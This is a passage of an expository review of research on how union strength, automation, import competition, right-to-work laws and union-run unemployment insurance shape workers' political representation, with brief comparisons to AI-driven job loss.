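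These districts might also differ from others in ways that produce both strong unions and attentive politicians, such as a habit of joining local associations. To deal with this, Becher and Stegmueller used the location of old mines and steelworks. By the early 1950s, unions had organized practically all of them, even in the South, where most employers had kept unions out. Union membership then spread to other workplaces nearby, including hospitals. Districts with more mining and steel jobs in 1950 still had more union members in the 2000s. When the researchers used only the differences in membership predicted by those 1950 jobs, they found an effect of 7.6 points, much the same as before.

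For the method to work, the old mines must affect today's representation only through today's unions. This is debatable, since a former mining district may have inherited a strong local Democratic Party as well as its unions. Becher and Stegmueller acknowledge that they can't completely rule out this kind of inheritance.

If the assumption is roughly right, workers' leverage may have mattered most at the beginning, when it helped create unions that outlasted it. Miners were unusually well placed to stop production, which helped them build unions. Fifty years later, after most American coal-mining jobs had gone, districts with a mining past still had more union members, and their representatives paid more attention to the poor.

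The effect was also about the same for public-sector and private-sector unions, although many public employees have no legal right to strike. It was larger on bills where the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had taken a position beforehand, which suggests that it came from deliberate political work. Unions worked partly through money, and an increase of one standard deviation in membership raised labor's contributions to a representative by about $178,500. They also helped elect more Democrats, who vote more like their poorer constituents than Republicans do.

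However, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in a well-known 2014 study of national policy that mass-membership groups, including unions, had little or no independent effect on what the government did. The two results can both be true, since unions could improve representation in the districts where they are strong and still lose most national fights because they are weak in so many others.

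### What members would act for

Unions with similar resources have used them for very different political purposes. *In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi 2013) compares four unions of transport workers. Two of them, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union on the American west coast and the Waterside Workers Federation in Australia, spent decades on causes that brought their members no material benefit. In 1938, Australian dockworkers refused to load iron bound for Japan, which was at war with China. In 1984, dockworkers in San Francisco refused for eleven days to unload South African cargo in protest against apartheid. The other two unions, the Teamsters and the International Longshoremen's Association on the American east coast, discouraged political causes unrelated to their members' interests.

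Ahlquist and Levi attribute the difference between the dockworkers' unions on the two American coasts to their founding leaders and the rules those leaders set up. Leverage doesn't explain it, because dockworkers on both coasts do the same work and can stop trade in the same way. The ILWU's first president, Harry Bridges, was a committed left-winger who also won good contracts. The union kept its officers' pay close to dockworkers' pay and made it easy for members to vote officers out. Members came to trust their leaders and went along with the union's politics as long as the contracts stayed good. Leaders of the Teamsters and the east coast union also delivered good contracts, but they took high salaries in return, and some members put up with corruption.

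Membership in the ILWU seems to have changed people's opinions. West coast dockworkers earn more when trade grows, yet their union opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement. In a survey, its members were more likely to distrust the agreement than otherwise similar people living nearby. Few of them are likely to have taken a well-paid job on the docks because they disliked trade, so selection probably doesn't explain the difference. OnLabor's *How Unions Can Expand Their Members' Community of Fate* explains the underlying idea that a union can lead its members to see other people as engaged in a struggle like their own.

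The ILWU's political strikes may have partly served the union's own interests. Their timing had little to do with contract negotiations before its long strike of 1971–72, but was closely related to them afterward. A one-day stoppage over a foreign war also shows employers that members will walk out when their leaders ask. Whatever the motive, the leaders could ask members to give up a day's pay for a political cause partly because they had already won those members some of the best blue-collar wages in the country.

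### Olson's by-product theory

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) offered a general explanation of why large groups pay for politics in this indirect way. He argued that people who would all gain from a law do not automatically organize to get it, because each will benefit whether or not they help.

Suppose a law would be worth $1,000 to each of a million workers. If they all gave $50 to a campaign, the chance of passing it would rise by 20 percentage points, so each would gain $200 on average for their $50. That is a good bargain for the group. But a single worker's $50 would raise the chance by only a millionth of that, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to the person who pays it. A self-interested person contributes only if

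Δ*p* × *B* > *c*,

where Δ*p* is the difference the contribution makes to the chance of success, *B* is the benefit to that person and *c* is the cost. In a large group, Δ*p* is close to zero, so nobody pays even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

Small groups have less trouble collecting contributions because each one makes a visible difference and people know who hasn't paid. A large group needs either compulsion or what Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that only members or contributors receive. Examples include cheap insurance and the unemployment funds that unions run in Sweden.

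According to Olson, large economic groups lobby mainly with resources that an organization has gathered for some other purpose, so their political influence is a by-product. Workers joined unions because the job required it, or for help in dealing with their employer and benefits such as insurance, and the union then used part of their dues to lobby. Some retirees' associations similarly fund their lobbying by selling services to members.

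### A free-rider example

A hypothetical factory has 1,000 employees who would earn $50,000 a year without a union and earn $55,000 under its contract. Each member pays $800 a year in dues. The union spends $600,000 a year negotiating the contract and handling complaints against the employer, and it spends the rest of the dues on politics. American law requires it to represent everyone in the bargaining unit, including employees who aren't members.

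If everyone has to pay the union $800, each worker is still $4,200 better off after the $5,000 raise, and $200,000 a year goes to politics. If payment becomes voluntary, a worker who stops paying still gets the raise and saves $800, while the union loses only a thousandth of its income. Every worker has the same incentive to stop paying, and the union also has to spend, say, $40,000 a year persuading people to continue.

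| | Everyone must pay | 90% choose to pay | 80% choose to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues income | $800,000 | $720,000 | $640,000 |
| Bargaining and complaints | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Persuading people to pay | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Left for politics | $200,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

When a tenth of the workers stop paying, the political budget falls by 60%, and when a fifth stop, it disappears, even though the union still has 800 members and the same contract. Someone who looked only at membership or wages would miss most of the loss of political influence.

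A selective incentive could solve the problem. If the union arranged a members-only insurance discount worth $850 a year to each member, a worker would be $50 better off paying dues than not paying. If the discount cost the union $100 per member and everyone stayed, the union would still have $100,000 for politics.

Weaker bargaining power would damage a union's political funding more than making dues voluntary would. Suppose foreign competition cuts the raise the union can win from $5,000 to $700. Dues of $800 would then be more than the raise, so the workers would be better off voting the union out, even where dues are mandatory. The union could lower its dues to $600, but that would only just cover bargaining. Either way, there would be no dues money left for politics, including for paying canvassers whose work never involved a strike.

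Unions can organize workers politically without economic leverage, but they often relied on that leverage to fund the work. If strikes no longer raise pay, as seems to have happened in American private industry after 1980, workers have less reason to join, and the political work eventually runs short of money.

Unions can delay this by shifting more of their resources into politics. American unions appear to have done so as their bargaining power declined, hoping to get from legislators what they could no longer get from employers. Public-sector unions have an extra reason to do it, because the politicians they help elect also set their members' pay. But a union with fewer dues-paying members can't sustain that spending indefinitely.

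### What right-to-work laws did

Some American states have passed so-called right-to-work laws, which make paying a union voluntary. In 1947, Congress explicitly allowed states to pass such laws. They let employees in unionized workplaces have the benefits of a contract without sharing its costs, as Marxist Sociology Blog's *Right to work laws really work* (2024) explains. Supporters say nobody should have to fund an organization they may disagree with. In other states, private-sector workers who object can refuse to pay for a union's politics, but they must still pay toward the cost of bargaining.

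Feigenbaum and colleagues compared neighboring counties across state borders from 1980 to 2016, when seven states adopted right-to-work laws. The counties had been similar beforehand. After a law passed, turnout in presidential elections fell by about 2 percentage points and the Democratic vote share fell by 3.5 points, relative to the county across the border. Unions' share of campaign contributions in the state also fell. Workers in nonprofessional jobs became 11 points less likely to say that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting, while professionals and managers reported no clear change. In Michigan, which passed its law in 2012, the combined revenue of eight large unions fell by nearly 10%, and seven of the eight cut their political spending.

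This is close to what happened in the imaginary factory. Researchers have never firmly established that right-to-work laws reduce union membership, but the laws seem to make unions spend more effort on keeping members and less on politics. The head of Indiana's union federation told researchers that unions there were doing more one-on-one education of members, "not necessarily political". A union that represented grocery workers offered cheaper phones and help with college tuition, which are the kind of selective incentives Olson described.

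The border comparison is stronger evidence than the rest. The researchers had no county figures for campaign money or contact with voters, so on those measures they compared entire states before and after right-to-work laws passed. States that passed these laws may also have passed others that hurt Democrats. Allowing for strict voter identification rules changed the results little, but allowing for a wider set of conservative bills changed the turnout results somewhat more. A lower Democratic vote is also only an indirect sign that workers lost political voice.

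### Solidarity and social pressure

The usual objection to Olson is that people also join unions out of loyalty to their coworkers or belief in the cause. If workers were as calculating as his theory assumes, unions would collapse once payment became voluntary, and often they don't. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* that no government employee in the country has to pay a union. Unions lost the fees that nonmembers had been forced to pay, but most members stayed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 34% of public employees were union members in 2017, and 32.9% were in 2025.

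Other evidence fits Olson better. Most French employees get the terms of a union agreement without joining a union, and few join. Four years after Michigan's right-to-work law, the state's branch of the Service Employees International Union had only 14.5% of its earlier revenue. But much of that loss probably occurred because Michigan had also stopped treating home-care aides as public employees, which ended the automatic collection of their dues.

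Solidarity and self-interest are also hard to tell apart. Some people pay dues to avoid their coworkers' disapproval, and since only contributors escape it, Olson could count this social pressure as a selective incentive. He thought it worked only in small groups and that most locals had grown too large for it. Records collected by Becher and colleagues suggest he was wrong about the locals, at least in recent years, since the typical one is still small. They also found that smaller locals were associated with more political influence, as one would expect if social pressure still worked. But the more kinds of motive Olson's theory includes, the harder it is to find evidence against it.

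Unions also have to work to maintain solidarity. When two Wisconsin locals negotiated their first contracts under the state's 2015 right-to-work law, their leaders tried to involve everyone in the shop to show them why the union was worth paying for. At a car-parts plant in Necedah, members of one local spent months holding meetings, rallies and matching T-shirt days, and the campaign brought older and younger workers together. It depended on having a contract to fight over and a workplace where people met every day.

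## Evidence from automation and import competition

A union loses that daily meeting place when a plant closes or machines take over most of the work. Researchers have used the spread of industrial robots and Chinese imports to test how much these losses harmed unions, and whether politicians then paid less attention to what unions wanted. The robot studies are the most relevant to the worry about AI, because the robots did work that people used to do.

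### Why unions declined

Researchers disagree about why unions declined. Some blame the economy, because machines and imports removed factory jobs and the new jobs were in services, where unions were weaker. Others blame politics, including right-to-work laws, hostile employers and governments that did little to restrain them. A third view is that workers came to need unions less. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Michael Hechter's argument that welfare states gave everyone the kind of insurance that unions had once reserved for members. If Hechter is right, unions that campaigned for public insurance were helping to remove one of the reasons for workers to join.

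In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that "technology" has been an excuse for political decisions that weakened workers, such as failing to protect union organizing and letting the minimum wage lose value. As one piece of evidence that new technology doesn't hurt workers by itself, they cite the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity grew quickly while unemployment fell and most workers' pay rose.

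That evidence is about jobs and pay, not unions. American union density kept falling throughout the boom, so a good labor market was evidently not enough to stop the decline.

Balcázar (2022) argues in *Unions and robots* that economic forces were working against unions before the law turned against them. Manufacturing had already shrunk before unions' steepest losses. Japanese carmakers, which used more robots, raised their share of the American market from 11% in 1978 to 21% in 1980. American companies automated in response, and unions accepted lower pay and benefits to keep plants open. These concessions helped pay for the robots, which left the unions weaker in the next negotiation.

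Neither explanation is enough alone. Canada has similar industries and technology to the United States, yet about 30% of its employees are still union members, roughly three times the American rate. Law and politics must explain much of that gap. But union membership rates also fell after 1980 in most rich countries, even though their labor laws were very different, which suggests that the declines shared some economic cause.

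The two causes can also work together. Suppose that 40 of a town's 100 workers have factory jobs and half of them belong to a union, while only a tenth of the 60 service workers do. The town has 26 union members. If ten factory jobs disappear and ten service jobs replace them, it has 22, although the membership rate in each industry hasn't changed. To restore the total to 26, unions would have to raise membership in services from 10% to about 16%. Machines or imports caused the shift in jobs, but whether unions can recruit the service workers depends largely on the law and on employers.

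Job shifts between industries can't fully explain the decline of unions in the United States, because unions also shrank within the industries where they had been strong. In manufacturing, the share of workers in unions fell from nearly 40% in the early 1970s to under 10%.

The comparison with AI depends on why unions declined. If politics was the main cause, the decline mainly shows what happens when governments stop protecting workers' organizations, and different laws might have prevented it. If automation was the main cause, the decline is a closer precedent, but how close depends on whether displaced workers found other jobs. A worker who moves from a unionized factory to a nonunion warehouse loses the union but still has work to withhold, whereas someone permanently displaced by AI would not.

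### How mediation analysis works

To show that robots weakened workers' political voice by weakening unions, researchers need to show both that representatives changed their votes as robots arrived and how much of that change went through unions. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator.

Suppose that robots arrive in half of a country's districts, and the districts were alike beforehand. A few years later, representatives from the districts with robots vote with unions 45% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. The total effect is a drop of 5 percentage points. Union density is also 2 points lower in the districts with robots. If each point of density is worth 1.5 points of voting, then

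total effect = direct effect + (effect of robots on density × effect of density on votes)

−5 = −2 + (−2 × 1.5).

Weaker unions therefore account for 3 of the 5 points. The other 2 have another cause. Perhaps companies with robots made more money and spent some of it on lobbying.

Researchers can check this with demediation, which adds back the votes that the lost union members would have brought. In the example, adding 3 points to the districts with robots would shrink the gap from 5 points to 2. If the gap closed completely, the loss of union members would explain the whole effect.

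The hard part is estimating the effect of a point of union density. A district with a long left-wing tradition may have both strong unions and a pro-union representative, even if the unions have little influence. If allowing for that tradition cut the estimated effect of a point of density from 1.5 to 0.5, unions would account for only 1 of the 5 points. Randomly assigning robots to districts wouldn't solve this problem, because union density still wouldn't be random. Standard mediation analysis has to assume that no such hidden factor affects both the mediator (here, union density) and the outcome. *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016) points out that this is a strong assumption that the data can't refute.

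### Robots and union membership in Europe

Agnolin and colleagues studied only the first step, the effect of robots on union membership, in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish only national membership figures, so the researchers estimated regional ones. They used a large European survey to estimate how likely each type of worker, such as a female doctor in her thirties in the Paris region, was to belong to a union. Then they used censuses to count the workers of each type in every region. Their regional estimates closely matched separate figures for Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

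The measure of each region's exposure to robots combined the region's earlier mix of industries with the number of robots each industry later installed nationwide. A region that had specialized in cars would count as highly exposed if the country's carmakers later installed many robots.

Strong unions might also encourage companies to automate, which would make robots look less harmful to unions than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used worldwide advances in computing, such as falling computer prices, as an instrument, meaning something that affects the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Cheaper computers made robots more attractive everywhere, regardless of how strong unions were in any one region. The estimated effect of robots then more than doubled.

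A rise of one standard deviation in exposure, or about 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered a region's union density by about 0.2 percentage points. Average density in these countries was falling by nearly 0.4 points a year. The 0.2-point drop equals 34.4% of a standard deviation in density, but that standard deviation is small because the study first removed lasting differences between regions and each country's yearly changes. The study compared regions within the same country, so it can't show how much of a country's overall decline robots caused.

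The decline seems to have come mainly from jobs shifting between industries. Industries that installed more robots employed a smaller share of the workforce afterward, and these tended to be the industries where unions had been strongest in 2002. Employment grew in industries such as logistics, where people often work alone and companies can easily replace one contractor with another. IZA World of Labor's *robots restructuring and union retreat*, a summary of the research, attributes the erosion of unions to the structure of modern employment, not to a loss of interest in collective action.

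Agnolin and colleagues found no clear fall in union density within the industries that installed the robots. One possible reason is that European factories have tended to cut jobs by hiring fewer people, so they kept their long-serving workers, who are more likely to be union members.

This doesn't show that membership inside those industries was safe. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a change of about one percentage point in either direction for a typical rise in exposure. The main model also used a single trend in people's willingness to join for each country, so it would largely miss a loss of interest confined to car workers. A version with separate trends for different sectors gave similar results, which makes this second problem less serious.

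### Robots and votes in Congress

Balcázar traced the effect of robots on politics in 412 American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using the AFL-CIO's scorecard of how often each member of Congress votes the way the federation wants. In 2005, for example, the federation opposed a bill that cut funding for job training. To avoid counting robots that American companies had bought because of local conditions, Balcázar predicted each district's exposure to robots from its industries in 1970 and the robots those industries later installed in five European countries.

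Balcázar expected robots to weaken unions in two ways. First, strikes would cost employers less because the machines would keep working, so unions would win less and fewer people would join. Second, robots would make skilled workers more productive. Unions tend to narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled pay, so these workers would have more to gain from going without a union. This second mechanism is almost the opposite of displacement, since skilled workers would lose interest in unions because employers value them more.

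One additional robot per thousand workers reduced a district's union membership by 2.6%, or about 700 people, and its union density by 0.07 percentage points. Density fell more where the share of college graduates had grown faster before the robots arrived. This fits the idea about skilled workers better than the idea that robots reduce union membership mainly through layoffs.

Representatives then voted with unions less often, but the manuscript gives different figures for the size of the drop. For each additional robot per thousand workers, it is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 1.3 in the introduction. In the results, it is 1.2 points with the main set of controls and 1.8 when Balcázar also accounts for earlier bargaining and strikes. Other researchers cite a 2024 version, *Globalization, unions and robots*, for the 2-point figure. The 2022 results support treating 1.2 points as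 the main estimate and 2 points as the highest estimate, 1.8, rounded up.

Even the 1.2-point estimate is for an unusually large difference between districts, one robot per thousand workers. The standard deviation across districts was only about half that, which would correspond to roughly 0.6 points. The estimate also depends on the controls. When Balcázar controlled only for demographic changes, it was about 0.7 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

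Balcázar then used demediation to examine whether robots affected representatives' votes through employment or through union density. Robots reduced employment, so unions might have lost influence because fewer people had jobs. After Balcázar removed the part of the effect that went through employment, representatives in districts with more robots still voted with unions less often. But Balcázar could no longer detect an effect after removing the part that went through union density.

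This suggests that robots affected Congress mainly by weakening unions, but the evidence isn't decisive. An effect that loses statistical significance may have shrunk without disappearing. The effect also faded when Balcázar removed the part that went through wages. Wages and unions could each explain the whole effect only if changes in one caused changes in the other. Balcázar thinks wages affected unions, because robots raised the pay of skilled workers, who then had less reason to join.

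Robots reduced the number of workers involved in collective bargaining but had no clear effect on the number on strike. Strikes were already so rare in these years that they could not have fallen much, so the lack of a clear effect doesn't show that workers' leverage was unharmed.

Balcázar also found no effect on public-sector unions. This is consistent with robots being the cause, since few robots do the work of government employees. If districts with more robots had turned against unions for some other reason, public-sector unions should have weakened too. However, the membership records leave out many government unions, so the check covers only part of the public sector.

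The evidence on other political activity is thinner. Labor's total campaign contributions did not clearly fall, while individual workers became about 3.6 percentage points less likely to donate, though this estimate was only marginally significant. In separate research, Agnolin found that American areas more exposed to automation had fewer political candidates from the occupations automation affected most.

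### Chinese imports and votes in Congress

Imports can remove factory jobs much as machines do, and American imports from China rose steeply after 1990. *Global competition, local unions, and political representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2025) studies how these imports affected votes in the House of Representatives. Districts that faced more import competition in the 1990s had weaker unions in the 2000s. Their representatives became less likely to vote for measures that helped people who lost out from trade, such as job training and longer unemployment benefits, even though more people in these districts needed that help.

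Becher and Stegmueller estimate that weaker unions account for about half of the fall in support for such help and about a third of the effect on trade votes, where representatives became less opposed to opening markets further.

The study has an advantage over Balcázar's because it used separate instruments for imports and for unions. The import instrument addresses the possibility that imports hit places that were already changing politically. The union instrument addresses the harder problem in mediation analysis, which is that something else, such as a left-wing tradition, might explain both strong unions and pro-union votes. But the study's results still depend on the assumption that the union instrument affects votes only through unions. The same researchers made this assumption about old mines and steelworks in their earlier work.

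### Problems with the membership records

Balcázar's study and much of Becher and Stegmueller's research rely on the yearly reports that union locals file with the Department of Labor, and count all of a local's members in the district where its office is. Balcázar considered the records highly accurate because unions can be fined, and their officers jailed, for false reports. But even when the reports are honest, this method can count members in the wrong district.

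Ahlquist and Thai (2026) found in *How Low Can You Go?* that this happens often enough to matter. New York State United Teachers counts as a local in the records and reports about 698,000 members from a single address, so Albany County seems to have more than twice as many union members as workers. New York City's teachers' union also reports about 200,000 of the same members.

Ahlquist and Thai compared the records with their own estimates based on the government's monthly household survey, which they made in much the same way as Agnolin and colleagues. The two sources agreed well for states, but for congressional districts the correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Dropping the largest locals and those that shared an address removed the impossible figures but hardly improved the match.

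The survey-based estimates understate the differences between places in the same state, and they can be checked directly only in a few large counties. But in those counties they tracked the survey's own figures much better than the union reports did.

Ahlquist and Thai estimated the effect of Chinese imports on local union density with each data source to see whether the choice of data could change a study's conclusions. For 2000 to 2007, every estimate was positive, meaning that density held up better where import competition was greater, but the largest estimate was about five times the smallest. For 2007 to 2014, the survey-based estimate was still positive, while those from the union reports were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Ahlquist and Thai meant this as a test of the data, not as a finding about trade, and they looked at local labor markets in a later period,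 so their results don't directly contradict Becher and Stegmueller's.

Still, they make it harder to trust any precise figure for how much of an effect went through unions. The errors in the records aren't random, because large unions often put their offices in state capitals and old industrial cities. So the studies don't necessarily understate the unions' share, as they would tend to if the errors were random. The findings about unions and Congress in the previous section rely on the same kind of records.

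Becher and Stegmueller have a partial defense, which Ahlquist and Thai acknowledge. In their work on poorer constituents, Becher and Stegmueller used membership as a sign of how strong union organizations were in a district, not as a count of the union members who voted there. A large union office may well help a local representative's campaign even if most of its members live elsewhere.

### When unions hold up or grow

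A 2023 study by John Ahlquist and Mitch Downey, described by Agnolin and colleagues, found that Chinese imports slightly reduced union membership within American manufacturing but increased it in other sectors, such as health care and education, where unions were stronger. A shift in jobs can therefore help or hurt unions, depending on how strong unions are in the sectors where the new jobs appear.

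The new members may not fully replace the old ones politically, since a nurses' union has less reason than a steelworkers' union to fight for tariffs or for retraining programs in steel towns. This might explain how representatives could become less willing to help people hurt by trade even if total union membership did not fall.

Robots may have mixed effects too. In *Machines Against Workers?*, Becher and Stegmueller dispute the common view that robots generally weaken unions. They point out that the leading economic model of automation leaves out unions, and that recent studies tend to estimate a single average effect. That average could hide differences between places where robots hurt unions badly and places where they did little harm or even helped.

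Theory gives good reasons to expect this. In the model from *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), automation weakens workers if it creates enough unemployment, because more people then compete for each job. But faster productivity growth makes each worker more valuable to a company over time, so companies hire more and workers can ask for more. Automation can also strengthen the position of the remaining workers, like the last crew at the imaginary port. Balcázar accepts that a strike by skilled workers could do more harm after automation, but thinks their weaker interest in joining a union outweighs this.

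### Why membership can't separate leverage from organization

Even a perfect mediation analysis of union membership would not show whether unions' influence came from leverage or organization, because a district that loses 700 union members loses potential strikers, canvassers and dues together. Representatives might respond to any of these losses, and the measured effect through membership would be the same.

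The part of the effect that doesn't go through membership is more informative, because robots can make a strike less damaging even if nobody leaves the union. If representatives responded to that loss of leverage, those from districts with more robots should have voted with unions less often even after Balcázar accounted for lower membership. Balcázar found no clear sign that they did. This is slight evidence that unions' influence depended on organization more than on leverage, because the estimates are imprecise and the membership records may be unreliable.

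Becher and Stegmueller found that at least half of the effect of imports remained after they accounted for unions. That remainder could include workers' loss of leverage, since employers facing cheap imports have less to fear from a strike. But it also includes everything else imports did to a district, such as changing which party its voters preferred.

A better test would examine places where robots had made strikes less damaging but unions had kept their members. Some European industries may fit this description, since Agnolin and colleagues found no clear fall in union density there as robots arrived. Their study did not measure whether workers there could still stop production or whether legislators still listened to them.

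## Rights and institutions that outlasted unions' bargaining strength

In the studies of robots and imports, unions lost members and strike power at the same time. Elsewhere, unions hold positions in law, in a political party or in the welfare system that they won when they were stronger. Some have lasted for decades after strikes lost much of their force. If these positions still give workers a say, people who expect to lose their economic leverage have a reason to use it while it can still win them lasting positions like these.

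### Why temporary power leads to demands for rights

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution, even though the new voters would then tax them. Handing out money until the danger passed would have been cheaper, but nobody would have believed a promise of more money later, because the rich would have had no reason to keep it once the crowds went home. Extending the vote solved this problem because the new voters could set the taxes themselves.

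In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish two kinds of power. A group's de jure power is the power that political institutions give it, such as the vote. Its de facto power is what it can do by its own strength. In that chapter they mainly mean force and unrest, but elsewhere they include lobbying and bribery, so a union's strikes and canvassing would both count as de facto power.

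In a simplified version of their model, citizens can threaten a revolution in some years but not in others, and *q* is the chance of a threat in any given year. The rich can pay each citizen at most *T* a year. A revolution would gain each citizen *R* a year, after allowing for what it destroys. The rich pay *T* in years with a threat and nothing in other years, and the citizens know this. If β is the weight that citizens give to next year relative to this one, then during a threat they value those irregular payments as much as a steady yearly income of

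*T* × [1 − β(1 − *q*)].

They revolt if this is less than *R*. Democracy would give them the full *T* every year.

Suppose *T* is $1,000, *R* is $600 and β is 0.9. If a threat arises in one year out of ten, the payments are worth $190 a year. This is less than *R*, so the citizens would revolt unless the rich extended the vote. If threats arise in eight years out of ten, the payments are worth $820 a year, and the citizens accept them without getting the vote. With these numbers, the rich can avoid democracy whenever *q* is above about 56%.

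So a group whose power comes and goes needs formal rights more than a group whose power is secure. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, responded with a welfare state. Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russia, where the reforms of 1864 gave peasants fewer seats in local assemblies in districts with more frequent unrest. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal result, so the cutoff in the example is only an illustration.

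The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, treats this commitment problem as central to their work. But their theory assumes that elites give up power deliberately. Treisman (2020) disputes this in *Democracy by Mistake*, concluding from a review of the transitions to democracy since 1800 that in about two-thirds of them the rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered.

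Early American labor law fits the theory better than later law does. In 1935, when workers' power to disrupt was near a peak, they got a law that obliges employers to bargain even in years without unrest. In 1947, Congress restricted unions again. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in their 2000 model that nobody could take the vote back. Their book gives reasons why democracy tends to last. For example, parties and unions grow up around it and will fight to keep it, and the majority may gain more control over the army. These reasons depend on citizens keeping some de facto power, which people displaced by machines might lose.

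### How elites can offset formal rights

People can also keep a legal right and get little from it. In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson describe landowners who profit from keeping wages low. When democracy gives the workers more formal power, the landowners spend more on lobbying, bribes or intimidation, until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected profit.

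Suppose democracy adds 10 points to the workers' power and each $1 million of spending adds 2 points to the landowners'. In the model, the landowners then spend exactly $5 million more than before democracy and get their way just as often. Acemoglu and Robinson say this perfect cancellation is a special case. It also requires that the landowners profit enough from low wages to justify the spending.

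After the Civil War, freed slaves in the American South gained the vote, but the old elite kept its land, its education and its ability to act together. The elite regained control once the last northern troops left in 1877, then used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away. The region's economy continued to depend on low-wage field labor for decades.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that workers are too numerous to respond with spending of their own, for much the same reason Olson gave. Unions are one way to overcome that problem, because they let workers organize some opposition to the landowners' extra spending. The loss of unions should therefore make formal rights easier for landowners to offset.

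In the southern case, however, machines that picked cotton helped to end the system, along with Black migration to the North, the civil rights movement and federal intervention. In the model, landowners who no longer need cheap labor have less to gain from controlling politics. Automation can therefore remove one motive for keeping workers powerless, although a rich elite might still want to avoid paying taxes to support people without work.

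In a later essay, *Economics versus Politics*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) warn economists about the political effects of weakening unions. Many economists would limit unions' power to raise wages, but a union that can't raise wages loses members and so has less power over the government's next decisions. Those decisions may then favor groups that were already dominant, and the resulting harm may exceed the efficiency gained by limiting the union.

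One example is Brazil, where a strike for better pay at a Scania truck factory was the first in a wave that challenged the military dictatorship. The movement produced the Workers' Party, which later helped force the military from power. A more tentative example is the United States, where weaker unions may have contributed to the rise in chief executives' pay and to financial deregulation. These cases are illustrations, and the argument doesn't imply that every union privilege is worth keeping. It applies best where unions act as a counterweight to richer and better-connected groups.

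### Unemployment insurance run by unions

In 1901 the Belgian city of Ghent began to subsidize the funds from which unions paid their unemployed members. Under what researchers now call the Ghent system, unions run unemployment insurance with state money. This arrangement gives people a reason to deal with a union whether or not it can win a strike.

According to the OECD, Norway and the member countries where union-affiliated bodies handle unemployment benefits were the only members where about half of workers or more belonged to unions in 2024. Belgium has a partial version of this system, in which the government also plays a large role, and the OECD reports that it is one of the few countries where union membership has risen since 1985. The figures below come from Kjellberg's *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (2025), except the latest Swedish figure, which comes from Kjellberg's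 *Trade unions in Sweden 2025*.

| | Do unions run unemployment funds? | Union density in the early 1990s | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 85% (1993) | 69% (2024) |
| Finland | Yes | 79% (1994) | 55% (2021) |
| Denmark | Yes | 77% (1993) | 68% (2023) |
| Norway | No | 57% (1993) | 50% (2023) |
| Belgium | Partly | | 49% (2019) |

In both Norway and Sweden, almost 80% of public employees belong to a union. In private companies, 64% of employees do in Sweden, but only 38% in Norway. The relative gap is especially wide in jobs with high turnover. In hotels and restaurants, 38% of Swedish workers are members, compared with 16% of Norwegians.

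The funds are not quite a selective incentive, because anyone can join a union's fund without joining the union, as about a quarter of the members of Swedish union funds do. Still, many people see the two as a package, and Swedish union members rank access to the fund third among their reasons for joining. Bandau (2018) cites research describing the Ghent system as the most important institutional driver of union membership. But according to later work that Kjellberg describes, introducing such a system did not by itself increase membership, and the effect depended on how generously the state subsidized the funds.

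In 2007, Sweden's new center-right coalition raised the fees for unemployment insurance funds, linked them to unemployment among each fund's members and ended the tax deductions for fees and union dues. Blue-collar workers, who lose their jobs more often, faced the highest fees. These changes reduced union density from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Unions lost 245,000 members in two years, or 8% of the total. Kjellberg, in *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007*, finds no comparable loss since the unions' defeat in the general strike of 1909.

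In 2014 the fees returned to roughly their old level, but not all the members came back. Union density among white-collar workers has since stayed at about 73%, while among blue-collar workers it fell from 64% in 2014 to 58% in 2024. The reform can't explain all of the decline, because blue-collar density was already falling by almost a percentage point a year before 2007. But a union that loses members also loses the workplace representatives who recruit new ones, so lowering the fees later may not reverse the losses.

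In Finland, the competition came from an unemployment fund outside the unions. Employers wanted a fund with no union attached, and in 1992 YTK opened to workers in any occupation. It is now the country's largest unemployment fund, with about 530,000 members, and covers one employee in five. Eurofound's *Union density falls* reports that in the early 2000s, unemployment funds covered 83.8% of the workforce with YTK and 74.7% without it. A long economic boom also reduced interest in unions in those years.

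Finland's government has also made union membership more expensive, which favors joining an unemployment fund without joining a union. Since the start of 2026, workers can no longer deduct union dues from their taxable income, although they can still deduct unemployment fund fees, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *What will change in taxation in 2026*.

Union density in Denmark is 68%, but a similar change has happened there. In 2002 a center-right government allowed insurance funds that cover all occupations, which helped cheap "alternative" unions grow. These unions generally don't sign industry agreements or have workplace representatives. They now have one in five Danish union members, and without them density is 54%. Høgedahl and Kongshøj conclude that, in general, unions that recruit through the funds become vulnerable to any change in the insurance rules.

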